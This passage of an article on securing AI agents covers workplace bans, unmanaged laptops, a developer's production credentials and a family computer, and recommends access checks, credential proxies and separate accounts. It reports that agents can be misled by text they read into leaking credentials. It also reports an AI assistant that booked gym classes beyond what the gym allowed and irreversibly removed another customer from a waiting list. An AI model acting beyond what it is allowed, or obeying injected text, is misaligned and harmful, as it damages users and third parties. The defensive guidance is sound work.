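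A temporary ban is reasonable for a company that hasn't decided what its agents may access. It is easy to impose and explain, and it prevents people from connecting an agent to the payroll system before anyone has checked the settings. But bans on named products go out of date quickly. Gartner's concerns covered Comet and Atlas, and OpenAI began to withdraw Atlas seven months later.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) agrees that caution makes sense but calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. The survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools supports part of this argument by showing that many people ignore bans, though it doesn't show how many others obey them.

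The bigger problem with blocking agents on work computers is that people may run them on personal ones instead. Thurrott's *Microsoft Agent 365 Platform Goes Out of Preview* reports that administrators can use Intune to block common ways of running OpenClaw on managed devices. Those policies don't apply to a laptop the company doesn't manage. If Maria forwards an invoice to her personal email and opens it with an agent at home, the company has no logs of what the agent does and no control over its settings.

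A ban therefore works better when the company also blocks unmanaged devices from its services and offers an approved agent for ordinary jobs. People then have less reason to move work to unmanaged devices, and fewer ways to do it. For research on public websites, the approved agent could run in the "logged out" mode that some developers offer, which gives it no access to the user's credentials.

### A developer with production credentials

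Maria's colleague Tom is an engineer whose laptop holds keys to the company's live servers. The access control on those servers should be the main protection. If his agent runs in a cloud environment with a copy of the code and no production keys, the servers will refuse its connections regardless of what text it has read. The agent can propose a change, Tom can review it, and a separate system can then install it.

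This only works if Tom always uses the cloud environment. If he starts a command-line agent on his laptop for a quick fix, that agent can probably use the keys.

Some jobs do require production access, such as investigating an outage. IMDA recommends giving the agent a placeholder credential and having a separate program insert the real one into each request. McKerchar warns that if the agent chooses the address, it could send the real credential to an attacker. The separate program should therefore set the destination. For changes that are hard to undo, it can keep the credential encrypted until Tom approves that specific request with a fingerprint or face check.

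Tom could still approve a harmful change that he didn't understand. The agent might also leak the source code, which it needs for its work. Even read-only access to server logs carries some risk, because logs often contain text that strangers typed into the company's website.

### A family computer

For Maria's family, a separate operating-system account for the agent should provide most of the protection. It is free, and Windows enforces the separation against command-line and desktop agents as well as browser agents. The agent's account shouldn't have administrator rights, and nobody should use it for banking.

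Maria would have to copy files into a folder that the agent can open, which is a nuisance but makes her choose what to share. The family should also move the passport scans out of the public folders. The agent could still reach the home network. For an always-on agent like OpenClaw, advice from Microsoft and IMDA suggests using a spare computer instead.

A separate account doesn't control what the agent does on websites where it is logged in. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Running it on a spare computer would not have protected the other customer. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly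 when those actions may affect other people.

### An employee's own laptop

If Maria uses her own laptop for work, the company can't rely on the laptop's settings. The company's best protection is the access check on its own services, which can refuse any device it doesn't manage. If the check blocks Maria's laptop, the company could give her a managed one, or a cloud computer that she opens in a window on her own machine.

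Work files can stay on a cloud computer instead of a user's laptop, so a command-line agent on the laptop has no local copies to open. A desktop agent is harder to exclude because it can read the cloud computer's window and click in it like any other. Microsoft Mechanics describes a feature that blacks out the screen when somebody tries to capture a sensitive file. This should prevent an agent from reading the file in a screenshot, but probably only if the company has marked the file as sensitive.

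The company also has to apply the access check to every service, including webmail. Otherwise an agent in Maria's personal browser could bypass the cloud computer.
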